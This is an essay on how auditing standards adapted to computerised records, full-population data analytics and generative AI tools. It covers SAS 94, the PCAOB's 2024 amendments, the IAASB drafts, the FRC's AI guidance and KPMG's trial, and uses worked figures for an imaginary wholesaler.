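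The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities praised the AICPA for studying the Equity Funding case and wanted such studies to become normal. But it also wanted auditors to accept a duty to search for fraud, and to examine controls that could prevent fraud even when they did not plan to rely on them. Existing standards let auditors ignore such controls. The Commission acknowledged that managers can often override controls, so better controls would not have been a complete answer.

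The GAO cited the Commission's call for a broader study of controls and issued extra standards for computer-related auditing in government, although the 1975 committee had seen no need for new computer standards. Besides examining the figures a system produced, government auditors were to review whether it supported management's policies and produced reliable results. If the system was already in operation, they had to determine whether it was meeting its objectives.

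### When records were no longer enough

Shortly before the committee reported, the AICPA issued its first auditing standard on computers, *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control* (1974), known as SAS 3. Auditors already had to study a company's accounting controls, which protect assets and keep the financial records reliable. SAS 3 applied that duty to computerised systems, so an auditor could no longer leave a control out of the study just because a program performed it.

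Auditors who did not want to rely on controls could still do more substantive testing, but that required good records. In 1977 the AICPA task force warned that people could alter computer records without leaving a trace. It thought such records might be of little use as evidence unless the company had adequate controls over who could change them.

In 1984 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board issued SAS 48, *Effects of computer processing on the examination of financial statements*, which added the company's methods of processing significant accounting information to what auditors must consider when planning an audit. It also covered when to bring in someone with specialised computer skills. An auditor at Alder therefore had to learn how the system worked before deciding how to test the accounts.

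The Board went further in December 1996. Its amendment, SAS 80, appears in PCAOB's *Evidential Matter* (1980), an AICPA standard that the PCAOB later took over. By then, some companies and their suppliers exchanged orders, invoices and payments only as electronic messages. Others scanned paper documents and threw the originals away. The Board recognised that it might not be "practical or possible" to reduce the risk enough at such companies with substantive tests alone. The auditor then had to test the controls or consider the effect on the audit opinion. The Board also told auditors to consider how long electronic evidence would exist, since a company might overwrite a file before the auditor asked for it.

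The 1996 amendment gave the general rule, and SAS 94 added examples in May 2001. AICPA's *The Effect of Information Technology on the Auditor's Consideration of Internal Control* (2001) describes a company whose computer orders goods by fixed rules and pays for them based on its own record of what arrived, with no other documents. If the system records 1,000 boxes when only 900 arrive, the order, the receipt and the payment can all agree, so an auditor could compare them all and find no error.

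The other example is a telephone company or internet provider whose computer logs each customer's use, calculates the bill and enters the sale in the accounts. If the system fails to log some calls, comparing the bills with the log will not reveal them. Customers might complain about calls they had not made, but few would report calls missing from their bills. The auditor needs evidence that the logging works, because the log is the only record of the calls.

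There was no single year in which testing records stopped being enough, because it depended on the company. The standards left the auditor to judge whether independent records still existed. Where they did not, the auditor now had to test the controls. An auditor could still check the computerised books of a company with a few buildings and long-term loans mainly against contracts and letters from lenders. Even then, if the auditor used information from the company's system for those tests, SAS 94 called for evidence that the information was accurate and complete.

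The AICPA also kept its older rule that good controls never entirely replace substantive tests, so a telephone company's auditor still had to test the bills even if the logging program had passed its tests.

### One test for a whole year

To rely on a clerk's check of payments, an auditor may need to examine 59 payments without finding a failure. The clerk might check one payment and forget to check the next, so each payment gives some new evidence. A program with the same input, instructions and stored data should give the same result each time, so repeating an identical test adds little. SAS 94 let auditors do less testing of an automated control because of the "inherent consistency" of computer processing.

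The auditor may need one test for each relevant condition. At Alder, the auditor could test one order below the credit limit, which the program should accept, and one above it, which the program should refuse. The results then apply to thousands of similar orders, provided the program and its data stay the same.

If an auditor tests the credit check in June and a programmer turns it off for the last two weeks of December, the June test will not detect the change. If orders are spread evenly over the year, a random sample of 59 would include at least one from those two weeks about 90 percent of the time. But the sample would expose the change only if the program should have refused one of those orders. Checking for changes to the program is therefore more useful than checking more orders.

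SAS 94 suggested tests of the controls that keep a program stable. The auditor might check that every change had gone through the company's approval process, that the company used the authorised version to process transactions, and that other general controls worked. General controls, such as limits on who can access the system, apply across many programs. The program's tables and files also need protection, because someone who raised a customer's credit limit from $5,000 to $5 million would defeat Alder's check without changing the program's code.

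The auditor could also show that nothing had changed. This was easier when a company used packaged software without modifying it. Another way was to keep a copy of the program and use software to compare it with the one in operation. To rely on the old test in a later audit, the auditor had to find out whether anyone had changed the control since.

This reasoning was older than SAS 94, which replaced text that already described testing a program at one date, then testing the controls over its modification and use during the rest of the period. In 2001 the Board added an explicit statement that this approach could reduce the amount of testing. It also warned that auditors would get less assurance at a company likely to permit unauthorised changes. Equity Funding had let people from outside its computer department use the machines, programs and files, so one successful test there would have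 provided little evidence about the rest of the year.

Many controls also combine a program with a person. Alder's computer might list sales above the credit limit for a manager to review. If the program does not change, one test may be enough to show that it lists the right sales. But the auditor still has to look at reviews from different parts of the year to find out whether the manager reads the list and acts on it.

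## Is testing every transaction better evidence than a sample?

By the 1970s auditors could use their own software to check a year's sales for breaches of a credit policy. Companies now keep far more of their records in systems that auditors can read, and some auditors analyse every transaction in an account. The PCAOB calls this technology-assisted analysis, and auditors usually call it data analytics. According to the release for the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), auditors use it mostly to work out where errors are likely, but some increasingly use it as a substantive test too.

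The software compares each entry with a rule or a prediction. A rule might flag every sale whose shipping date differs from its invoice date. To use predictions, the auditor predicts each amount, perhaps from a price list or a model of past sales, and the software flags entries that differ by more than a set margin. Because the software checks every entry, the comparison has no sampling risk.

Nonsampling risk remains even when auditors test every transaction. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023) lists several ways a test of a whole population can miss a material misstatement. Someone may have "cleansed" the data first and removed records that looked wrong. A test of recorded sales does not reveal unrecorded sales, and it may not address the risk that managers override controls. False records can also agree with each other, as they did at McKesson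 & Robbins.

### An example with 500,000 entries

Suppose Alder's sales ledger has 500,000 entries, one for each invoice line, and 500 of them are wrong. The auditor writes a rule that flags 10,000 entries, including 450 of the wrong ones.

The rule catches 90 percent of the errors and clears 98 percent of the correct entries. Because Alder has 999 correct entries for every wrong one, 9,550 of the 10,000 flags are false alarms, and the auditor has to look at about 22 flagged entries to find one error. Checking all 10,000 at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The auditor spends nearly 2,400 of those hours on correct entries.

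A random sample of 10,000 entries would take just as long to check and contain about 10 errors. The rule therefore finds about 45 times as many errors in the same time.

The 490,000 unflagged entries still contain 50 errors, though the auditor does not know that. Suppose the auditor checks 300 of these entries at random and finds no errors, which will happen about 97 percent of the time. By the same calculation as for a clean sample of dollars, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the unflagged entries are wrong. That upper limit is about 4,900 entries, nearly a hundred times the actual number of errors.

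Without the software, checking 300 entries from the whole ledger and finding no errors would have given an upper limit of about 5,000 errors. Running the rule over half a million entries lowers that limit by only about 100, because the limit depends on how many entries a person checked and how many those entries represent. To lower it to 500, the auditor would need to check about 2,900 unflagged entries and find no errors.

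The auditor may reasonably believe that the rule did better than this, but that belief needs its own evidence, such as a validation study. If the rule flagged 180 of 200 known errors from earlier audits, that 90 percent catch rate would suggest that it missed about 50 errors this year while catching 450. This estimate holds only if the new errors resemble the old ones, which don't include any errors or frauds that earlier audits failed to detect.

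The number of missed errors matters even when each one is small. If the average error is $400, 50 missed errors come to $20,000, but 4,900 come to almost $2 million. Auditors allow for this with performance materiality, a figure they set below materiality to leave room for small and undetected errors. The IAASB advises that auditors still need it when a test covers the whole population.

So the best use of 2,500 hours is probably to check the transactions the rule flags and a random sample of the rest. The sample gives some protection against errors the rule can't detect. The weighted sampling method of Shekhar and colleagues combines the two steps.

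### Dealing with the flags

Few audit budgets allow 2,500 hours for one test, so auditors look for ways to review fewer flags. The IAASB's 2023 guidance allows two of these methods under certain conditions.

An auditor may check a sample of the flagged entries if there is a reasonable basis for drawing conclusions about all of them. The IAASB suggests first dividing mixed flags into more uniform groups, for instance by value or date. Checking only a sample brings back sampling risk, even though the software tested every transaction. If Alder's auditor checked 200 flagged entries at random, about nine would be wrong. That projects to 450 errors among the 10,000 flagged entries, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 200 to 840.

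The auditor may also refine the rule if the results differ from what they expected of the population. The rule may have processed the data incorrectly, or a mid-year change of computer system may have corrupted the records for some months. But the IAASB rules out adjusting a test just to reduce the work or to produce the same number of flags as last year. An auditor who knows the data are poor should deal with that before running the test.

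An auditor could easily break this advice without anyone noticing. Suppose the auditor widens the rule's margin so that it flags 2,000 entries and catches only 300 of the errors. The work falls from 2,500 hours to 500, and missed errors rise from 50 to 200. A random check of 300 unflagged entries would include any of those 200 errors only about 11 percent of the time. The audit file would look much the same whether the auditor had a good reason for the change or was short of time, unless it recorded the first results and why the auditor changed the rule.

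### What kind of test is it?

How much an auditor can conclude from such a test also depends on how PCAOB standards classify its purpose. Auditors use risk assessment procedures to decide where misstatements are likely, then respond with tests of controls and substantive tests. A substantive test is either a test of details, which examines items in an account, or a substantive analytical procedure, which compares recorded amounts with what the auditor expected.

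The classification matters most for significant risks, which need special attention and include fraud. For these, the auditor has to perform tests of details, not just analytical procedures.

The same software can produce all three sorts of evidence. In an example from the IAASB, an auditor charts monthly sales by product and sees that some are higher than expected. The sales director mentions a new bonus plan for those products, and the auditor concludes that fictitious sales are more likely. This is risk assessment, which helps the auditor decide where to look. If Alder's auditor multiplied the units shipped by an average price and compared the result with total sales, that would be an analytical procedure. Matching each of the 500,000 entries with its order and shipping record would be a test of details.

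Some procedures fall in between. Firms told the PCAOB that software can predict the right amount for each item, add up the predictions and compare the sum with the recorded total. This works on individual items, like a test of details, but depends on an expectation, like an analytical procedure. An IAASB (2019) working paper had already reported uncertainty over whether some technological tools were audit procedures at all, or only produced information, such as drone pictures, on which auditors then performed procedures.

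Several commenters asked the PCAOB to judge evidence on its merits rather than by its category. There is a good argument for this, since matching two files that Alder produced counts as a test of details, but a prediction based on its customers' own purchasing records might be stronger evidence. The categories are crude, but they prevent an auditor from treating a plausible chart as a test of the account. The PCAOB kept them because its research had found no analytical procedure that could by itself provide enough evidence for a significant risk, and none of the commenters offered one.

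### The PCAOB's amendments

The PCAOB began studying auditors' use of data and technology in 2017. It proposed amendments in June 2023, received 21 comment letters and adopted a revised version on 12 June 2024. The SEC approved it that August. The amendments are meant to reduce the chance that auditors who use this software will sign an opinion without enough evidence.

The PCAOB reported that some auditors avoided the software because they were unsure how regulators would treat it. Its inspectors also found auditors who used the software but did not properly evaluate flagged items or the reliability of data from the company. The evidence that uncertainty about the rules deterred auditors is weak, since the PCAOB did not say how many firms avoided the software for that reason. Firms also invested different amounts in the tools, so cost may explain part of the difference in use.

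The PCAOB first had to describe a test of details, because its standards had never done so. Its proposal contrasted tests of "individual items" with analytical procedures, but dropped the contrast after firms objected that it was inaccurate or unnecessary. The final text describes a test of details as applying procedures to "items included in an account or disclosure", and requires the auditor to apply suitable procedures to each item selected. It leaves the auditor to decide what an item is, so the classification of procedures that fall between tests of details and analytical procedures remains unsettled.

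#### Investigating flagged items

The proposal would have required an auditor who used criteria to pick out items to consider whether those items indicated a misstatement, a control problem, a new risk or a need to change the audit plan. Commenters said existing standards already covered much of this. The PCAOB narrowed the rule to tests of details and removed the parts on risk assessment. The auditor should now determine whether the flagged items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls.

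Commenters also asked whether auditors had to investigate every flagged item. The PCAOB declined to prescribe the amount of work but allowed auditors to group items with a common feature. If hundreds of payments differ from their invoices because of exchange rates, and the contracts permit this, the auditor may be able to examine them together. Unrelated items may not be suitable for grouping.

The PCAOB added a reminder of auditors' existing duties for entries they did not select. An auditor who tests specific items should determine whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement among the rest, and test them if there is. At Alder, this clearly applies if the auditor used the rule to choose 10,000 entries to test. If the auditor instead says that the rule tested all 500,000, no entries are left untested on paper, even though the same 50 errors were missed.

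Some commenters asked whether it would be sufficient evidence if software checked every transaction and flagged none. The PCAOB would not say, because circumstances vary too much. It gave the example of a test that matches the quantities a company invoiced with the quantities it shipped. Even if all the quantities match, the auditor may need to examine a sample of evidence from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders and payments. The PCAOB was right not to promise that a clean result would be enough, since forged records can also match.

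#### One procedure, several purposes

To help assess risk, an auditor might analyse how much Alder paid new suppliers. In the same run, the software could match every payment with an approved order and an invoice, which is a test of details. The PCAOB had never prohibited using one analysis for both purposes, but auditors were unsure whether they could count the same evidence towards both.

The proposal required the auditor to "design and perform" the procedure to achieve each objective. Commenters feared that auditors would have to know every purpose in advance, although analysis often turns up something useful nobody was looking for. The PCAOB removed those words. Under the final rule, an auditor who uses a procedure for more than one purpose "should achieve each objective of the procedure". If the payment match did not work, for example because half the orders were missing from the file,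 the auditor could still use the list of new suppliers but would need another test of the payments.

### Outside information that passes through the company

The most disputed amendment concerned records, such as purchase orders and shipping documents, that a company receives from outsiders and then gives to its auditor. The company may have altered them before the auditor received them.

Under the new paragraph .10A of *AS 1105*, the auditor should first find out where the information came from and what the company did with it, then either test the information for changes or test the company's controls over it. To test Alder's file of customer orders, the auditor could compare it with the orders as customers sent them or get copies directly from the customers. Changing a date from European to American format would be harmless, but changing 100 boxes to 1,000 would misstate the order.

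The proposal had called for tests of the company's controls or procedures. Many commenters took this to mean that controls always had to be effective before an auditor could rely on the information, which would have been a problem at smaller companies with few formal controls. The final version made clear that auditors could test the information itself instead. An investor group wanted a similar requirement for digital information that auditors obtain directly from outsiders, but the PCAOB thought its general rules on reliability covered that.

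The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents US public company auditors, still objected to paragraph .10A and in July 2025 asked the PCAOB to postpone it by a year without delaying the other amendments. It argued that the wording was unclear and that some readings would impose large costs for little benefit. It also quoted SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce's warning that the standard "could be very expensive". When the SEC approved the amendments, it had encouraged the PCAOB to issue guidance, but none had appeared.

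In September, the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) let auditors sometimes skip the separate test without being treated as breaking the rule, but it did not postpone the paragraph. Auditors have to consider the risk of misstatement, how much they rely on the information and what their other work has shown. If they conclude that there is no more than a remote possibility of changes that would make the information unreliable, inspectors will not object to the missing test. The examples WICPA reported followed in October.

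This gave auditors most of what they had asked for without changing the paragraph, but it also weakened the paragraph's protection against fraud. An auditor may think alteration unlikely because Alder's staff say that orders enter the system automatically and nobody edits them, but staff who were altering orders would probably say the same. The policy statement's other conditions help, because an auditor who sees a high risk of false sales should find it harder to skip the test.

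The amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The PCAOB kept that date even though it postponed its new standard on firms' quality control by a year. For companies that use the calendar year, the amendments first affect the audit of the 2026 accounts, which auditors will finish in early 2027. As of December 2026, inspectors therefore have hardly any completed audits from which to judge whether the amendments work.

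### The international drafts

The AICPA had already revised its evidence standard for audits of private companies. Under SAS 142, issued in 2020, auditors evaluate information from any source by its relevance and reliability, including its accuracy, completeness, authenticity and susceptibility to bias. The standard covers the use of automated tools but does not require them. Some commenters on the PCAOB's proposal wanted examples like the AICPA's, which show one procedure serving several purposes. The PCAOB left them out of its standard because the technology was still changing.

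The IAASB has taken longer. It started work on audit evidence in March 2019, published a draft in 2022, and then widened the project to cover how auditors respond to risk. On 5 August the IAASB (2026) published new drafts of three standards: ISA 330 on responses to risk, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. Its members had approved them unanimously in June, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026).

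The draft of ISA 500 changes the definition of audit evidence. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, explains that information would become evidence only after the auditor had applied audit procedures to it. Alder's ledger file and its bank's list of customers' payments would both be inputs. An auditor could not count a large file as a large amount of evidence before doing any work on it.

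The draft would require auditors to evaluate the relevance and reliability of this information, whereas the existing standard requires them only to consider these qualities. It lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would decide which of them matter for the purpose of each test. For a file of Alder's orders, authenticity would matter if the auditor wanted to prove that the sales were real, and completeness would matter more in a search for unrecorded sales. The auditor would then test the controls over the information or check it another way. The requirement resembles the PCAOB's paragraph .10A but is not limited to information that outsiders sent to the company.

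Under the draft of ISA 520, the auditor's prediction would have to be precise enough to detect a misstatement, and the auditor would have to investigate any difference above a threshold no higher than performance materiality. This limit is too loose for data split into small pieces. Suppose Alder's performance materiality is $150,000 and the auditor predicts each month's sales separately. If every month is overstated by $140,000, no month crosses a $150,000 threshold, but the year is overstated by $1.68 million. In a paper on earlier versions of the drafts, AUASB staff (2026) suggested guidance that thresholds should be lower for disaggregated data and that auditors should not raise them after seeing the differences.

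### Dropping the minimum test

ISA 330 now requires some substantive testing of every material type of transaction and balance, even where the auditor sees little risk. The IAASB proposes to remove this minimum and rely on a more thorough risk assessment. This is the most contentious change in the drafts, and it has little to do with software. Auditors could also respond to some risks by testing controls alone, if the inherent risk was not near the high end and the controls reduced the risk to an acceptably low level. They could not do this for significant risks.

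The AUASB's staff warned in March 2026 that dropping the required minimum of substantive testing could be a problem, because risk assessments may be wrong and controls can fail. American standard-setters gave a similar reason in 1972 when they refused to let controls replace substantive testing entirely. The AUASB's staff also noted that the PCAOB still requires substantive tests where the risk is low. The IAASB argues that a fixed minimum does not fit an audit planned around risk. But software has made at least a basic test of every material account less work, so saving effort is a weaker reason to drop the minimum than it used to be.

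The IAASB is taking comments until 15 December 2026. It is separately surveying investors and lenders on topics including technology and accounts that are material but carry little assessed risk. The IAASB aims for final standards in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan 2024-2027*, 2026). They would take effect at least 18 months later, so auditors are unlikely to have to follow them before 2029.

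### Should a standard name the technology?

The IAASB decided against any requirement specific to technology, even a conditional one. It argued that general principles would last longer while tools were changing quickly. The new drafts put advice on technological tools in an appendix to ISA 500 and still allowed auditors to do everything by hand. The PCAOB took much the same approach. An investor group had asked it to consider requiring certain kinds of analytical software, but it judged that to be outside the project's scope.

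Others wanted more detail. In 2023 the AUASB complained that the first ISA 500 draft lacked a focus on technology. The IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2026) records that some respondents to that draft wanted a definition of "automated tools and techniques". The new drafts replace the phrase with "technological tools" and describe what the new term covers. Firms that commented on the PCAOB's proposal often supported general principles but asked for examples, which suggests they found the principles hard to apply.

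Neutral wording does have a practical advantage, because it can cover new methods. The existing ISA 330 defines substantive procedures as consisting only of tests of details and substantive analytical procedures. The draft defines them as including those two, so a future technique that fits neither category could count. The draft also gives guidance on whether emerging technologies undermine the assumption that an automated control works consistently. That assumption is the basis for testing a program once a year, but it is less safe for a program that changes as it learns.

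The weakness of these standards is that they do not specify how many errors a tool may miss. For samples, auditors have to set a tolerable error and an acceptable risk of missing it. The PCAOB did not add a comparable requirement for auditors who apply a rule to every entry, or give an example of how many unflagged entries to check. It could have asked auditors to estimate what their test misses, without naming any technology.

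The IAASB is putting its advice on AI in four separate, non-binding guides. The first came out by November 2026, as the Singapore accountancy body ISCA noted in its *International News* (2026).

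## When may an auditor rely on a generative AI tool?

A program that matches invoices with shipping records gives the same result each time an auditor runs it on the same files. Standard-setters relied on that consistency when they let auditors test an automated control once and trust it for the rest of the year. Generative AI tools produce text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Those used in auditing mostly rely on large language models, which have learned patterns from huge collections of writing. These tools are less predictable. An auditor who gives a model the same contract and the same question twice may get two different answers, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. The supplier may also update the model after a firm tests it and before an auditor uses it.

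An agentic tool also chooses some of its own steps. If an auditor uses one to check whether Alder, the imaginary wholesaler, recorded its December sales in the right year, the tool might choose which shipping records to open, which orders to compare them with and when to stop. Small errors can build up over these steps. If a tool gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, it will complete ten steps without an error only about 82 percent of the time.

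The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published on 30 March, was the first guidance on these tools from any audit regulator. It adds no new requirements. In the accompanying statement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC explained that it was codifying good practice and had not found a quality problem it needed to fix.

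### Three kinds of risk

The FRC's first category is deficient output, which covers invented facts (hallucinations), omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. A summary of one of Alder's contracts might cite a clause that does not exist, or leave out the customer's right to return unsold goods. The auditor can also cause deficient output, for example by uploading last year's memo with outdated facts. The FRC attributes some of these errors to models reproducing patterns in language "without true understanding". A firm can count how often a model misses a return clause without settling the disputed question of whether models understand anything.

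Auditors can also misuse a correct output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises those it finds. An auditor who mistakes the lease summary for a summary of the whole contract may miss another obligation that belongs in the accounts.

The third category is a firm's methodology that overstates what the tool can do. AI can read every contract a company has, yet provide weaker evidence about each one than an auditor who reads it closely. The FRC warns that it may be impossible to compare the two numerically, and leaves the matter to professional judgement. This is rather premature, because a firm could test its auditors and the tool on the same contracts, using questions with known answers, and count what each missed.

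### What firms can do about deficient output

Firms can reduce the risk of bad output through tool design, certification (the firm's process for confirming that the tool works), staff training and rules, and human review. A firm that does more of one can justify doing less of another.

A designer can split a job into smaller steps, make the model cite the passage behind each statement, and send any arithmetic to a calculator. Fixed rules can reject an output that lacks a citation or falls outside a plausible range. The FRC also suggests having one model review another's work, or prompting the same model again with different priorities. A second review helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first model missed, just as an auditor's tests help only to the extent that they catch errors the company's controls missed. The same limit applies to using AI models as judges.

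Certification applies to a tool in a particular use, so a tool certified for board minutes still needs testing on contracts. Because firms usually can't inspect the data a supplier used to train a model, they have to rely more on testing its output, including on unusual cases and cases where the model may be overconfident. If staff write their own prompts, the central tests are a weaker guide to how the tool will perform on an audit, and the FRC expects that more review may be appropriate.

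### How much confidence is enough?

How good a generative AI tool's output must be depends on how the auditor will use it, and the FRC sets no fixed minimum. A firm may accept a tool that often fails if it still lowers the overall audit risk.

Suppose Alder's auditors would find a material revenue error 60 percent of the time by testing some contracts by hand. With an AI tool, they would find it 90 percent of the time when the tool works, but the tool fails on one audit in five, and then they find nothing. Overall, they would find the error 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of the time, so the tool is still an improvement. But the auditors need to know the failure rate to draw this conclusion, because if the tool fails on two audits in five, the figure falls to 54 percent and testing by hand is better. They could learn that rate only from a validation study.

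This is roughly where statistical sampling stood in 1964, eight years before the profession published any figures.

### From a thousand contracts to the audit file

The longer of the FRC's two illustrative cases is about revenue. Auditors often test a selection of contracts to check whether a company recorded its sales correctly. In this case, an imaginary audit firm builds a tool to pick the riskier contracts. Suppose the firm uses it on 1,000 of Alder's contracts.

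The audit team first has to show that Alder and its contracts meet the firm's criteria for using the tool. The software then cuts each contract into numbered passages. Using a prompt that the firm's specialists wrote and tested, the model extracts passages that could signal trouble, such as a bonus, a refund or an unusually long term. Some signals need interpretation, such as whether Alder hands over the goods all at once or over time. The model evaluates those in a separate step, with a separate prompt for each signal, and can flag uncertain cases for the auditor to decide. A calculator turns the results into a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

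To set the threshold, the firm decides how much assurance it needs about revenue, subtracts what its other procedures provide, and works out how well the tool must find risky contracts to supply the rest. This follows the logic of the audit risk formula without using figures. With a lower threshold, the firm tests more contracts and misses fewer risky ones.

The audit file records that the team used an AI tool, why Alder met the criteria, which contracts the tool selected, which signals it used to select them, and the results of the auditor's own tests. The firm keeps the rest of the evidence about the tool centrally.

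The auditor checks only that the tool's overall result fits what they know of Alder, and nobody reviews how it classified each contract. The FRC accepts the tool's performance in certification tests as "a good proxy" for its performance on real audits. This is reasonable if Alder's contracts resemble those in the tests and the model has not changed since.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 contracts are risky, and the tool selects 100, including 34 of the 40. The other six are among the 900 that nobody tests. The FRC's hypothetical firm trains its auditors to watch for signs that the tool has missed risky contracts while they test the selected ones. But testing contracts whose return clauses the tool found is a poor way to discover clauses it overlooked. Checking 60 of the 900 at random would find at least one of the six about a third of the time. SAS 39 required auditors to project the errors in a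 sample to the rest of the population. The FRC calls the selected contracts a sample, but the auditor can't project their errors this way because contracts below the threshold had no chance of selection.

The other safeguard is that the tool can pass hard questions to a person. Schindler (2026), in *The most useful question about AI in audit*, thinks an audit stays defensible when auditors know which answers to hand back to a human. This safeguard catches a wrong answer only if the tool flags it as uncertain. The FRC's firm partly tests for this by including some deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the tool refers them to a person.

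### When checking the output is enough

An auditor who checks everything a tool produces can sometimes do without assurance about the tool itself. The FRC's earlier guide, *AI in audit* (2025), discusses an auditor who uses a language model to research a company's business environment. If the auditor checks every output against the source it cites, the FRC thinks the audit file may need less documentation of the tool. The evidence then comes from the sources, so how the auditor found them matters much less.

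A generative AI tool saves time when information is slow to find but quick to confirm. An auditor might take a day to discover that one of Alder's main customers has closed half its shops, but five minutes to read the newspaper report that the tool found.

The FRC's other 2026 case, a tool that summarises board minutes, is less favourable. Auditors read minutes for signs of risk, such as a lawsuit or a dispute with a lender. The tool summarises each meeting, identifies themes across the year, and combines the two into a final summary with a citation for each point. The prompts instruct the model to include borderline matters.

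Suppose Alder's minutes run to 300 pages, and the summary makes 40 points. Checking 40 citations at three minutes each takes two hours and should expose most invented or distorted points. It will not reveal that the summary left out a lawsuit, because an omission has no citation to check. To look for omissions, the auditor has to read all 300 pages, which takes ten hours at two minutes a page. The FRC's imaginary firm requires its auditors to read the full minutes, so the tool can direct their attention but saves them little or no reading.

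The firm considered building a more complex system that might let auditors skip reading the minutes, but decided that current models might not be consistent enough and that reading the minutes was the more efficient way to get the confidence it needed. The audit file records that the auditor used the tool to focus the review, and how the output affected further work.

### The earlier example: unusual journal entries

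The main example in the 2025 guide is closer to traditional audit software. An imaginary firm tests a listed retailer's journal entries for fraud. Staff post these entries to the ledger, and staff at Equity Funding used them to create false assets. The firm can score how unusual each entry is with either a statistical method or a neural network trained on the retailer's data. It freezes the neural network before using it on live audits, and the audit software allows only the latest approved version. The firm can therefore test a tool that stays the same.

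A model that looks for unusual entries can flag correct ones and miss false ones that look normal. If staff regularly post entries to the wrong accounts, the model may treat those entries as normal. The firm therefore also runs fixed rules, including one that flags combinations of accounts its specialists consider odd. Even together, the model and the rules might have missed the fraud at McKesson & Robbins, because its false paperwork followed a routine.

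The auditors also have to understand why the tool picked an entry. In the example, it flags some entries because their amounts are uncommon for their description and time of day. The amounts turn out to be right, so other entries with the same description may be the odd ones. The auditors examine those too and find that someone recorded the wrong description for genuine transactions. If the tool had listed the flagged entries without explaining why, the auditors would have had no reason to look further.

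The guide also covers what belongs in the audit file for any AI tool that contributes evidence: the version, the data or prompts the team entered, how the team checked that the data were complete and accurate, and how it used the results. If the team ran the tool several times, the FRC lets it decide whether to document every run or only the last. Documenting only the last is risky with a generative tool. Suppose a tool detects a real problem in 80 percent of runs. An auditor who runs it up to five times, stopping as soon as it reports nothing, will get a clean result about two times in three. If only that run goes on file, a reviewer can't tell whether the tool found the problem earlier.

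### How the large firms certify their tools

Both guides rely heavily on certification, so it matters how well firms certify their tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined certification at BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC, mainly using information the firms supplied in 2024. It covered all automated tools that help auditors assess risk or gather evidence. Most of these tools did not use AI.

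All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing the output with the expected result or reviewing the code. Some had no written policy for the process. Only two recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates, while others covered them in training materials. Some firms had never formally certified older tools.

Most firms recertified a tool only when something changed, and they generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice. Two firms asked those people to confirm each year that nothing significant had changed, and one firm required recertification at least every three years. Relying on someone to notice changes works better for software the firm updates itself than for a language model, which a supplier may update without changing the version number. In its 2025 guide, the FRC asks firms to document how they ensure such a tool remains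 suitable.

A firm could regularly rerun the tool on a fixed set of contracts with known answers, but a small set would reveal little about changes in accuracy. If the share of return clauses the tool catches fell from 95 to 90 percent, a rerun on 20 contracts with such clauses would show, on average, only one more miss.

None of the six firms formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. They mostly tracked how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences, and one firm reported usage against targets. Usage figures don't show whether auditors who use a tool find more misstatements. The FRC urged firms to develop ways to measure the tools' effect on quality, and to adapt certification to AI as soon as possible. At the time of its review, the firms used generative AI only for things like chatbots that assist staff, not to produce audit evidence, though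 their practice may have changed a good deal since.

### KPMG's trial

By 2026 KPMG was testing AI agents on a whole audit. The agents checked the financial statements of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British listed companies, while KPMG's staff did the normal audit (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*). Cath Burnet, the firm's UK head of audit, said the results agreed "in most cases" and that the agents offered deeper insights in some areas. Ingham reported dozens of agents, while Kobie (2026), in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, reported 100. According to Kobie, staff instructed the agents, gave them data from earlier audits where needed, checked their work throughout and signed off the results.

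Running both audits side by side was sensible, much like Honeywell's comparison of samples with full counts in the 1950s. But Honeywell's full count was close to the true value, whereas KPMG compared the agents with auditors, who can also be wrong. The phrase "in most cases" could also mean 60 percent or 99 percent. If the company's accounts were sound, agents unable to detect any fraud might still have agreed with the staff. A stronger test would plant known errors in several companies' records, as Neter and Loebbecke did for sampling formulas, and count how many the agents and the auditors each found.

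Burnet also said that using AI to test every transaction, where auditors used to take samples, gives "quite a different level of assurance". The FRC was more cautious and warned that evidence about each item may be less conclusive. In *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, Germer (2026) was more sceptical about AI in auditing and pointed to large firms' recent failures to control hallucinations.

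### Can auditors vouch for work they can't redo?

The FRC insists that the firm and the person who signs the opinion remain accountable for an audit when AI is used. The AICPA took the same position in a practice aid in October, according to Bacudo (2026) in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*. The partner in charge should understand the tools, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them correctly. Burnet calls KPMG's approach "AI-enabled, human assured" and does not believe AI will ever run an audit.

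This argument has some merit. Partners have always signed for work they did not do themselves, and a firm that has to answer for a tool's mistakes has a good reason to test it.

But being responsible for an error does not help anyone notice it. A partner can ask a junior auditor what they looked at and why. A language model can also produce an account of its reasoning, and the FRC's 2026 guidance suggests including one with the output. The 2025 guide says that explanations of AI tools may be approximate or constructed afterwards, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right. A firm that uses one model everywhere may also repeat the same mistake at every client, whereas a hundred junior auditors will make a variety of mistakes.

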